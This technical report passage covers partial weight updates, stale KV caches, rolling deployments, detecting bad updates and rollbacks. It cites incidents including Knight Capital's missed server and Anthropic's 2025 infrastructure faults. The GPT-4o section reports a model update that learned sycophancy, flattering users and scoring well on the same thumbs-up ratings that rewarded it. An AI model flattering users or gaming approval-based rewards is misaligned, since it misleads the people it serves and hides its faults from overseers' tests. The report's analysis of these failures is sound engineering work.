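Layer swaps come closer to a partial overwrite, since both source models work. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 to 40,000 examples each. They trained some copies on mathematics in English and others on following general instructions in another language.

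Restoring the original weights in the first five and last two of a mathematics model's 32 layers did not reduce its gain in mathematics. When the researchers instead restored the rows of weights that had changed least, they had to keep more than 70–80% of the model updated to preserve the full gain. Seven of 32 layers is 22%, so by either method the model could lose about a fifth of its update without losing the new skill, provided the restored weights were in those layers or rows.

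Bandarkar and colleagues then filled the outer positions with layers from a language model. On mathematics problems in Swahili, the original model scored 24.8%, the mathematics models averaged 29.5% and the mixtures averaged 32.4%. In Japanese, the mixtures scored lower than the mathematics models, 38.5% against 42.7%. Averaging the layers at the boundary to soften the transition did not help significantly. The researchers attribute this to the short fine-tuning, which had not moved the models far apart. They leave open how far two models can diverge before a swap fails.

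In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) tested models that had trained for much longer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 10 billion tokens in each of six languages, so that each model wrote its reasoning in its own language. Replacing ten of its layers (13 to 22, counting from zero) with the English model's raised the French model's average score from 72.4% to 74.7%. The German, Spanish and Swahili models also improved.

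Any window that extended beyond layer 22 made the French model largely stop reasoning in French. In the Chinese model, even a window of layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of its reasoning switch to English partway through. The mixture still produced intelligible text, but it had lost a behaviour learned in fine-tuning, and a test that scored only final answers might not reveal this.

The direction of the weight changes is a better guide to where the swaps worked than their size, which was similar in all layers. In layers 13 to 22, the changes for different languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was much lower near both ends of the model.

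Both teams were looking for swaps that help, so their results probably make mixing look safer than it is. An interrupted transfer can stop at any point, including partway through a layer. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) mixes models within layers, taking attention weights from one and feed-forward weights from another, but it also chooses the pieces deliberately.

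### Old values, zeros and random numbers

When an in-place update is interrupted, the tensors it hadn't reached keep their old values. An engine that starts from an incomplete file has no old values, so the missing weights may be zeros, random initial values or whatever was in that memory before.

Zeros can be surprisingly mild. Apart from normalization, a transformer layer computes

x′ = x + Attention(x)

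x_next = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

If all the weights in the layer are zero, both additions are zero and the layer passes x on unchanged. Models can often do without one layer, but how much performance suffers depends on the layer. *No Free Swap* (2026) tested which layers Qwen3-8B could do without and reports that perplexity rose by 2.5% for layer 17 and 9.6% for layer 7. Random weights make the layer add noise to x, although Zhang and colleagues' residual networks tolerated even that in the blocks that were safe to reset.

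The first and last weight matrices in a language model have no such bypass. If the first, which converts tokens to numbers, is all zeros, the model receives the same input whatever the user types. If the last is all zeros, every possible next token is equally probable.

In some language models, setting a few individual weights to zero ruins the model. Yu and colleagues called these super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they are critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but does not show that every model has them. In some models, removing the largest weights had no effect, so engineers cannot find super weights by size alone. If a super weight kept its old value after a small update, it would probably do little harm, because the new value would be nearly the same. But even a tiny zero-filled gap could destroy the model if it included a super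 weight.

### Likely damage in four cases

Literature searches found no experiment that interrupts an overwrite between two versions of a language model and measures what the mixture can still do. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) comes close. It describes seven faults in weight transfers that all left the engine running a different model from the trainer's. In five of them, the job ended normally with normal-looking metrics. The researchers also introduced faults deliberately, but to check their detection tests.

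The verdicts in the table therefore rest partly on inference.

| New version | Likely result of stopping halfway | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One small training step later | Close to both versions | Inferred, with some support from training on unreliable networks |
| Fine-tune of the same base | Often usable, but may lose new skills or behaviours | Measured for chosen layer swaps, inferred for arbitrary stopping points |
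| Separately trained, same shape | Probably useless | Measured for averages of small models, inferred for overwrites |
| Different shape | Loading error, or a useless model if it loads | Inferred |

*Distributed Training under Packet Loss* (Weintraub, Banner and Orda, 2025) provides the best support for the first verdict. They trained Llama 2 7B on 64 GPUs over a network that randomly lost 10% of its packets, so the GPUs' copies of the model were never quite the same. Perplexity changed by at most 0.8%. However, later training steps could correct earlier errors, and the result does not show how well any one mixed copy worked.

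Mixing old and new weights is especially safe across a single reinforcement learning step, because the step leaves nearly all the 16-bit weights unchanged. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes changes to a trillion-weight model that compress to a few gigabytes. *Mutable Inference* (2026), a design for a chip that learns while it answers requests, allows layers to come from different steps. It limits how far each layer may lag behind and uses a layer's new weights only once all of them are in place.

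*Deep Partial Updating* (2020) updated only some of an image classifier's weights. Choosing those weights carefully gave 92.85% accuracy, slightly more than the 92.73% from a full update, but choosing them at random gave 82.21%. In both cases, training had adapted the updated weights to the fixed ones. If installing a fine-tune is interrupted, the new weights have not been adapted to the old ones that remain, so the result could be worse than the random choice.

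When two models have different layer widths, most tensors from one do not fit the other, and loading software should report an error. A difference in depth is harder to catch. If a 36-layer model and a 32-layer model have layers of the same size, the first 32 layers of the larger model fit the smaller one, and software that ignores unexpected tensors could load them and discard the last four.

The missing experiment would be easy to run for fine-tunes. A researcher would need two published versions of an open model and a short program that copies the first 10%, 20% and so on of the tensors from one version into the other, in loading order, and tests each mixture on old and new skills.

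## Requests and servers caught between two versions

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and a long answer can take minutes. If the weights change during that time, the new version has to finish an answer the old one began, even if the update goes perfectly. A similar problem arises when a service has many servers and updates them one after another.

### What happens to an answer in progress

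vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* describes three ways to pause generation before an update:

| Mode | Answers in progress | New requests during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Abort (default) | Stop at once, and the client gets the part written so far | The engine rejects them, and clients should retry |
| Wait | Running answers finish first, and queued ones start after the update | The engine rejects them, and clients should retry |
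| Keep | Freeze, then continue with the new weights | The engine queues them |

In wait mode, a single version generates each answer, but the update cannot begin until the longest answer ends. After an abort, a client can resend the prompt with the partial answer attached. The new version then continues the old version's text, much as in keep mode.

The operator must also decide what to do with the KV cache. For every token, each attention layer computes a key k and a value v, which the engine stores to avoid processing the whole text again at each step. To produce the next token, the layer computes a query q and combines the stored values:

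output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the attention weights aᵢ add up to 1. After an update, q comes from the new model weights, but the stored keys and values come from the old model weights.

Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, and the operator pauses the engine in keep mode after 400 tokens of the answer to load new weights. The model then generates another 600 tokens. If the operator retains the cache, the first new token depends on about 2,400 entries computed with the old weights. By the end of the answer, the cache has gained about 600 new entries, but four-fifths of it is still old. Even the new entries differ from what the new version would have computed without the old cache, because the layers work on results that already draw on it.

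If the operator clears the cache, the engine recomputes all 2,400 entries with the new weights before it continues, but the 400 tokens the old version wrote remain. If the old version had begun to give dangerous instructions, the new one would have to continue from a half-finished set of them. The operator can remove the old version's influence completely only by discarding the partial answer and starting again.

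### Updating between two tokens

In conventional reinforcement learning, the trainer waits for a whole batch of answers. As the shorter answers finish, each GPU has fewer to work on and becomes less efficient. Developers often generate enough answers for several training steps at once, but the later steps then train the model on answers from an outdated version of it.

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) avoids the wait with in-flight updates. Some GPUs generate continuously while others train. After every training step, the generating GPUs pause briefly, receive the new weights and continue the same answers with the same cache. A long answer can therefore contain tokens from many versions of the model, with the oldest at the start.

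They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 17,000 mathematics problems, using 48 GPUs to generate and 80 to train. The comparison was a conventional run that generated answers for 32 training steps at a time. With 64 steps, training diverged. The researchers split the speed of learning into two factors:

reward gained per second = reward gained per answer × answers per second

PipelineRL gained as much reward per answer as conventional runs with 8 or 16 steps. It also produced answers about twice as fast as the 32-step run, so it reached the same reward in about half the time. However, the researchers estimated the 32-step run's speed by extrapolating from measurements on four machines.

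To measure the effect of stale caches, Piché and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of 222 training steps. They generated answers of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next checkpoint roughly every 64 tokens, and calculated the KL divergence from the newest version. These mixed answers stayed much closer to the newest version than answers generated entirely by an old one. Recomputing the cache after each update brought them only slightly closer, so the researchers kept the stale cache. The small difference is plausible because a single step changes so few 16-bit weights.

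In-flight updates do not always replace all of a model's weights at once. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 training libraries, reports that PipelineRL replaces all the weights between two passes through the model. Another library, open-instruct, has an in-flight mode that sends tensors one by one and keeps generating in between, so some tokens come from a mix of old and new weights.

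### How much version mixing training tolerates

Several later projects also keep the old cache. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that in-flight updates made generation up to four times faster without reducing accuracy. *Motif 3* (2026) keeps the cache too, but trains only on answers at most one step old.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, chose to clear the cache when training a 4-billion-weight model to repair software. Its tasks run for up to 100 turns and can span several updates. The model has recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text and revise it at every token. Attention caches and summaries from before an update both shifted the probabilities of the next token. Clearing the cache was one of several fixes that together raised the average reward on a small set of training tasks from around 80% to over 93%, so the separate effect of clearing it is unknown.

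Answers also age after the model has finished them. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measure an answer's lag as the average, over its tokens, of the number of updates between writing and training. Suppose version 7 wrote the first 400 tokens of an answer, version 8 wrote the other 600, and the trainer uses the answer at version 10. The lag is

(400 × 3 + 600 × 2)/1,000 = 2.4

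Of the 2.4-update lag, only 0.4 arose while the model was writing, and the other 2 came from waiting in a queue. In tests with an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, allowing a larger lag slowed early learning, most clearly when the limit was eight updates.

Raw accuracy can overstate the harm from a small version lag. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of up-to-date answers were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one version behind. The gap vanished when the researchers compared problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to still be in progress when an update arrives.

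Results for larger lags conflict. *RLAX* (2025) found similar progress per step with lag limits of 16 and 32. In *GAC* (2026), runs with lags of 8, 16 and 32 updates collapsed at about steps 220, 150 and 130 and never recovered, while a run with no lag stayed stable.

The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate η and the number of training steps S between deliveries of new weights. Runs became unstable above a roughly constant value of Sη. If a run with S = 8 is stable up to a learning rate of 0.000002, one with S = 16 should be stable only up to about 0.000001. Among runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of steps before collapse, so a long period of rising reward does not prove that a run is stable. The experiments used models of at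 most 8 billion weights and none of the usual corrections for old answers.

### Old caches in a deployed service

Training can tolerate some bad answers because it averages over thousands of answers. The trainer can also discard answers from the old version, or adjust each token's influence by comparing its probability under the old and new versions. But a user receives a single answer without these corrections. Successive releases also usually differ more than the versions produced by successive training steps.

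In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) tested released models by giving each new version a cache that its predecessor had computed. They then asked 192 questions that required looking up a value in a long list. The table gives results for lists of about 32,000 tokens. The last column shows 1→0 transitions as a share of the answers that the new model got right with its own cache.

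| Update | Accuracy, own cache | Accuracy, old cache | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

In the third row, the old cache improved average accuracy but made the new model miss 13 of the 49 answers it otherwise got right. In a separate test with ordinary questions, the same model gave the wrong place for a man's death because it confused him with his son. On a scale from 0 to 100, the old cache changed next-token probabilities by 3.5 in web text of 32,000 tokens and by 30.6 in the lookup task, so a quick check on ordinary prose could easily miss such errors.

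A cache can also carry behaviour from one version of a model to another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has only been pre-trained, tended to repeat the question and scored 0% on the lookup task. When given a cache from the instruction-trained version, it scored 91% on lists of 2,000 tokens. An old cache of a system prompt might therefore preserve behaviour that a developer had tried to remove, although Tao and colleagues did not test refusals.

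*CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found similar risks in small models whose adapters changed repeatedly. Reusing old caches could erase most of an update's benefit. Reuse was safe in 37 of 72 update conditions, but 17 required recomputing every layer from the first affected one onwards. The paper's method can avoid much of that recomputation, but a service that updates every few weeks can simply clear its caches and accept a brief slowdown.

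Clearing the cache matters even when no answer is in progress. Engines often share cached text between requests, for instance when every conversation starts with the same system prompt. vLLM identifies a stored block by a hash that does not cover the weights, so if old blocks remain after an update, a new request can match them and use the old version's keys and values. vLLM's clear-cache option also resets an external cache, if the operator has configured one. An operator who wants to keep that cache can instead add a different "salt" to requests for each version, so that old blocks no longer match.

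### Version labels on tokens

vLLM can record which weights produced each part of an answer. The operator sets a label after loading the new weights, while generation is still paused. For the 1,000-token answer above, the record would assign tokens 0 to 399 to "v7" and tokens 400 to 999 to "v8".

If v8 proves faulty, an investigator can use these records to find every answer it contributed to. The investigator can also see whether a harmful sentence was generated before or after the update, and so which checkpoint to test.

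vLLM does not check the labels, so they cannot prove which weights were in memory. Storing a hash of the loaded weights with each label would make the label more trustworthy. The labels also identify the weights that chose each token, but not those that computed the cache, so the operator needs a separate log of when the engine cleared the cache. Ordinary chat requests return labels only if the client asks for them. If a client resubmits an aborted answer, the count restarts at zero, so the investigator must add 400 to each new position to account for the earlier tokens.

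### Servers on different versions

A rolling update replaces the model on a few servers at a time so that the service stays available. Until the last server is updated, the service has a mixed fleet, with some servers running the old model and others the new one. Chat software usually sends the whole conversation again with each message, so any server can write the next reply.

Suppose one of eight servers has the new version and a router picks a server at random for each message. The chance that a ten-message conversation gets at least one reply from the new version is

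1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 74%

When half the servers have changed, 99.8% of such conversations involve both versions. A user may notice a change of tone or a contradiction. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, may be at greater risk. One version could make a plan that the other misreads, or leave a file half edited in a way that the other could handle incorrectly.

In training, *Laminar* (2025) creates a mixed fleet on purpose. It updates each server as soon as that server finishes its batch, and answers are typically fewer than three versions old. Each answer is a separate training example, so mixing versions does less harm there than in a long conversation with a user.

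Session pinning sends every message in a conversation to the same server. On its own, pinning only delays the switch to the new version until that server updates. It also wastes capacity when some conversations need much more work than others. Liu and colleagues pinned tasks to servers to reuse their caches, and one server had 186 simultaneous requests while the others had 8. Sending new work to the least busy server instead, with a cap on each server's load, cut the time per training update from 22 minutes to 11.6.

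A draining server stops accepting new requests and finishes its current ones before it updates. At 50 tokens per second, a 32,000-token answer takes about 11 minutes, and the server does less and less useful work as its other answers finish. Draining eight servers in turn could reduce capacity by up to an eighth for nearly an hour and a half. Waiting for whole conversations to end takes much longer, because users may leave one open for days, so the operator needs a cut-off.

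Separate pools keep the old and new versions on different servers. New conversations go to the new pool, and existing ones stay in the old pool until they end. If each pool must handle the full load, a service with 100 servers needs 200 during the change. It needs fewer if servers move to the new pool as old conversations finish. The pools can safely share cached text only if its identifiers include the version. Separate pools also allow a limited first release, which the next section covers.

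Putting an external router in front of independent vLLM servers adds another chance for error, because the operator must pause, resume and label each server separately. A script that skips one leaves it on the old version or with the wrong label.

### Knight Capital's missed server

A server missed during an update caused one of the best-documented deployment failures, in ordinary trading software with no learned model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight, a stockbroker, accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

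In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, Knight moved the code that stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterward.

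On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept buying and selling, making 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

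While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg as well.

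## Detecting a bad update and rolling it back

Knight's staff restored old code before they knew what was wrong, which spread the fault to seven more servers. To recover from a bad update, an operator has to notice it, identify the faulty component, and have a complete earlier version ready. No single check catches every fault, so developers combine several and usually start with those that need the fewest resources.

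### What each check can catch

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Damaged, incomplete or outdated copies | Harm done in training, errors in later conversion |
| Fixed prompts with known outputs | Loading errors, such as swapped blocks or the wrong tokenizer | Bad behaviour that the correct weights produce |
| Capability and safety tests | Forgetting, weakened refusals | Behaviour without a test, rare failures |
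| Limited release | Problems that appear only in real use | Rare or slow harm, and faults that users like |

For the fixed-prompt check, a developer loads the new weights into an engine known to work, runs a few dozen prompts and records the probability of each next token. Each server runs the same prompts after loading the weights. Comparing its probabilities with the recorded ones works better than comparing text. If two tokens have probabilities of 40.1% and 39.9%, a harmless rounding difference between two chips can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer may differ completely. To decide how large a difference counts as a failure, the developer loads the same weights several times and measures how much the probabilities normally vary.

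The prompts need to be varied enough to reach every expert in a mixture-of-experts model, and the servers should run them under realistic load. The bug in Anthropic's search for the most probable tokens, described earlier, depended on the batch size. Anthropic found that the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and that the bug's behavior changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. Engineers could easily have missed it by running the prompts only once on an idle server.

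A model can pass this check and still be worse than the version it replaced, because the check only confirms that the server runs the model the developer trained. To find forgetting, the developer has to give the old and new versions the same tests and compare their answers. The tests should cover abilities the update was not meant to change, such as other languages, required formats and refusals.

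In a limited release, the developer gives the new version to a small share of users, a group engineers often call a canary, and compares their experience with everyone else's. If nothing goes wrong during a waiting time, or soak period, the developer gives the new version to more users.

### How many test questions are enough

Suppose an update turns 5% of test answers from right to wrong (1→0 transitions) and 2% from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 3 points, say from 80% to 77%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a loss of this size, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the update makes no difference. If both versions answer the same questions, the number of questions needed is roughly

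n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 + 0.02)/(0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 610

The constant 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If the developer instead compares two overall scores as though they came from unrelated sets of questions, the formula becomes

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23)/(0.80 − 0.77)² ≈ 2,940

for each version. The paired test needs far fewer questions because 93% of the results do not change, and it ignores them. It uses only the number of answers lost and gained:

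z = (lost − gained)/√(lost + gained)

With 610 questions, the developer should see about 30 losses and 12 gains, which gives z ≈ 2.8, above the threshold of 1.96. With 200 questions, the expected counts are 10 and 4, and z is only 1.6. Detecting a smaller net loss takes many more questions, about 7,100 if 5% of answers became wrong and 4% became right.

Testing many abilities separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one will show a change 64% of the time even if the update did nothing. Lowering the level to 0.25% per test reduces this to about 5%, but each test then needs about 1,160 questions instead of 610.

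Detecting rare failures requires even larger tests. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, a test with 610 prompts has a 54% chance of missing the problem. A developer would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update passed nearly all of these checks. OpenAI used automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on testing by in-house experts, safety tests, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a release.

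OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The experts who felt uneasy about the new version were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of them explicitly flagged. OpenAI went with the test results, which favoured a release, over the experts' unease.

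The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users would therefore tend to score well on both the reward and the test.

OpenAI completed the rollout within two days and recognized the problem by 27 April, about three days after the first users got the update. The rollback, which began the next day, took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Some users had the faulty version for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, though not all of them would have used the new version.

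A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but only if staff had looked beyond approval ratings during it. OpenAI promised that problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality could block a release even when A/B test results were good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had little information to explain it.

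### Infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic took longer to find the three faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025, even though users complained early.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to servers set up for longer texts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
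| Configuration error on TPU servers | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Rollback on 2 September |
| Faulty search for the most probable tokens | 25 or 26 August | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5, suspected in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these reports from ordinary complaints and opened an investigation only in late August. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but engineers did not immediately connect the increase to the change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status entry for the incident, first listed Opus 3 as affected on 12 September, more than two weeks after the deployment that caused the problem.

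A fault in a small share of requests can reach many people. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 50 messages would have a 33% chance of at least one error. The actual errors clustered, because the router tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server. Some users were therefore affected much more than others, which made their reports contradictory.

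Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canary groups. It attributes the failure partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes, which made the faults hard to see in test scores. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

An overall average would also have been a poor way to detect the fault. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of normal answers and 10% of answers from misconfigured servers. If those servers handle 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 2.064%. By the unpaired formula, engineers would need about 760,000 rated answers from before the change and as many from after it to detect that rise. If the servers handled 16% of requests, the overall rate would be 3.28%, and about 2,500 rated answers from each period would be enough. Comparing the two types of server directly would take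 only about 135 rated answers from each, however few requests were misrouted. Operators should therefore break results down by server type, hardware and configuration.

Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, which could catch a routing error that tests in a separate environment would miss. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

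### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic traced the decline of Claude Code in 2026 to three changes in the product. The model's weights and the service that runs them were unaffected.

| Change | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

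The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users could switch back, and Anthropic added several reminders, but most kept the default. After more complaints, the company reversed the change.

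The reasoning bug was harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the model can later refer to its reasons for an edit. To save computation, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. But the code kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, leaving only the latest block. With little record of its reasons, the model repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

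Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

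Anthropic started investigating complaints in early March and published its findings on 23 April. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April. By then, Anthropic had reversed the first change and fixed the bug, but had not yet introduced the length limits. Complaints are therefore a poor guide to a system's current state, because they may refer to an earlier version and some users may not have installed the repaired program. Anthropic also lost users' trust because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reports that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and quotes one who did not believe the company had found every problem.

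Restoring older weights would not have fixed any of these problems. To find the cause, engineers need a dated record of every change to settings, prompts and code as well as to weights. Even with such a record, the investigation was difficult because the changes overlapped and affected different users at different times. Anthropic promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, and to use soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

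### GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026

Outsiders can rarely tell which component failed unless the company publishes an account. Two recent incidents involved GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in late September 2026. On 13 October, Pingoru's *Degraded performance in GPT-6.1 Sol Work mode* (2026) recorded a problem in ChatGPT's Work mode and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 27 October, OpenAI reported another incident affecting three of its developer services. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) gives no cause, and news searches found no later explanation. "Degraded performance" can also mean slow or failed responses, so neither incident is good evidence of a faulty model update.

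A status entry may omit the cause even after the incident is closed. In May 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.5 was performing worse for some users. According to Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), OpenAI applied a remedy after about eight hours and closed the incident the next day. The published updates do not include the cause.

### What a rollback requires

A rollback is itself an update, so it can stop partway, load incorrectly or leave servers on different versions. To start one, the developer needs the old weights. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. An archive protects against permanent loss, but a quick rollback also requires a copy close to the servers and everything else the old version used.

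A safe arrangement is to store each release as one package containing the weights, tokenizer, configuration, system prompt, engine version, hashes and recorded outputs for the fixed prompts, because parts from different releases may not work together. If a new tokenizer has renumbered its tokens, the old weights will treat many words as different ones. A newer engine may expect tensors in another order, as SkyRL's developers discovered. Prompts can also cause problems, as when the length limits Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, also lowered a test score for the older Opus 4.6.

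As after any other update, the operator must also clear the KV caches or keep those of different versions apart.

The speed of a rollback depends on spare capacity. Suppose a service has 100 servers, can take ten out of use at a time, and needs 15 minutes to drain and reload each group. A full rollback then takes two and a half hours. If the operator keeps a second full set of servers on the old version for the first days after a release, the router can switch almost at once, but the service needs twice the hardware during those days. Keeping only ten servers on the old version costs much less and lets the operator move the most sensitive requests to them first.

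It helps to write down the conditions for a rollback before release, such as a net loss of 3 points on a core test or any confirmed case of a specified dangerous behaviour. The rollback plan should name a person who can order one without calling a meeting. Numerical triggers alone would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, so the plan should also allow a pause when several experienced testers object, even if they can't yet explain what is wrong.

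Staff can rehearse the rollback plan by restoring the old package on a few servers, comparing its outputs with the recorded ones and timing each step. They should repeat the rehearsal after every engine upgrade, since that is when an old package is most likely to stop loading properly.

When releases are frequent, an operator may have little experience with the version it would roll back to. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol after seven days (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days*, 2026). A fault that takes weeks to notice, like Anthropic's routing error, could be present in both the current version and its predecessor. Keeping several earlier releases ready is therefore safer, just as a training run keeps several checkpoints.

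### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring the weights changes only future answers. A user may already have followed bad advice, and an agent may have sent emails, bought goods or deleted files. Knight could not recover its losses by switching off Power Peg. An operator can reverse some actions, but needs a log of what the model did and which version did it. For irreversible actions, requiring human approval in the first days of a release offers more protection than a fast rollback.

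The faulty version may also have written records that the restored version will read. A coding agent leaves changes in a repository, and a chatbot may save notes about its users for later conversations. OpenAI has seen such notes worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence that they do so broadly. If a sycophantic version saved a note that a user's risky plan was brilliant, the restored version could read the note and praise the plan too.

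A bad update can also affect later models, because developers train them on conversations, user ratings and text written by earlier models. For example, ratings collected while a sycophantic version was in use would partly reward flattery. If each record has a reliable version label, the developer can exclude everything from that version. Otherwise, the only safe choice is to discard all data from the affected period, including good answers from servers that still ran the old version.

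A developer also cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. It can withdraw the file and warn users, but they have to replace their own copies.

### Rolling back to a version with a known flaw

If the old version has a safety flaw that the update was meant to remove, the operator can either roll back and accept that flaw for a while, or leave the faulty update running until a corrected version is ready (a "forward fix").

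Suppose the old version reveals private data in 20 conversations a day, the new one gives dangerous medical advice in 300, and the two harms are equally serious. A rollback takes one day and a forward fix takes seven. Waiting for the fix leads to 7 × 300 = 2,100 harmful conversations. Rolling back first leads to 300 + 6 × 20 = 420.

That calculation assumes people use the old version as they did before. If the developer has published details of the privacy flaw, attackers may exploit it as soon as the old version returns. At 400 cases a day, rolling back would lead to 300 + 6 × 400 = 2,700 harmful conversations, more than waiting would. An operator may be able to avoid this by blocking the known attack with a filter or switching off the feature that exposes the data.

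Forward fixes are also risky, because they may take longer than planned and a hurried correction has had less testing than the old version. Anthropic's token-selection fault in 2025 began with an attempt to properly fix an older precision problem. When the new code failed, Anthropic rolled it back, then replaced the approximate search with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4, although engineers had not reproduced the fault there. This was a sensible precaution because the earlier code had a workaround for its known problem and returning to it had few drawbacks.

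In most cases the operator should restore the old version first, with extra protection against its known flaw, then test the correction without time pressure. If both versions are too dangerous, the remaining choice is to switch the model off. A chatbot's users can usually wait, but switching off a model that is steering a car could cause a crash.

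## Update rules for vehicles and medical devices

When an update breaks a hosted model, the operator can send requests to other servers while engineers repair it. A car or an implanted device has no spare to take over, and it may lose power or its connection halfway through an update with no engineer nearby. Switching it off may be as dangerous as letting it run. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it should do if an update fails.

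### Safe states

Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, a repost of the main international rules on vehicle updates, defines a safe state as a way of operating after a failure "without an unreasonable level of risk". The safe state depends on the device and the situation. A parked car can stay parked, but a car on a motorway can't safely stop in its lane, so it may have to hand control to the driver or pull over slowly.

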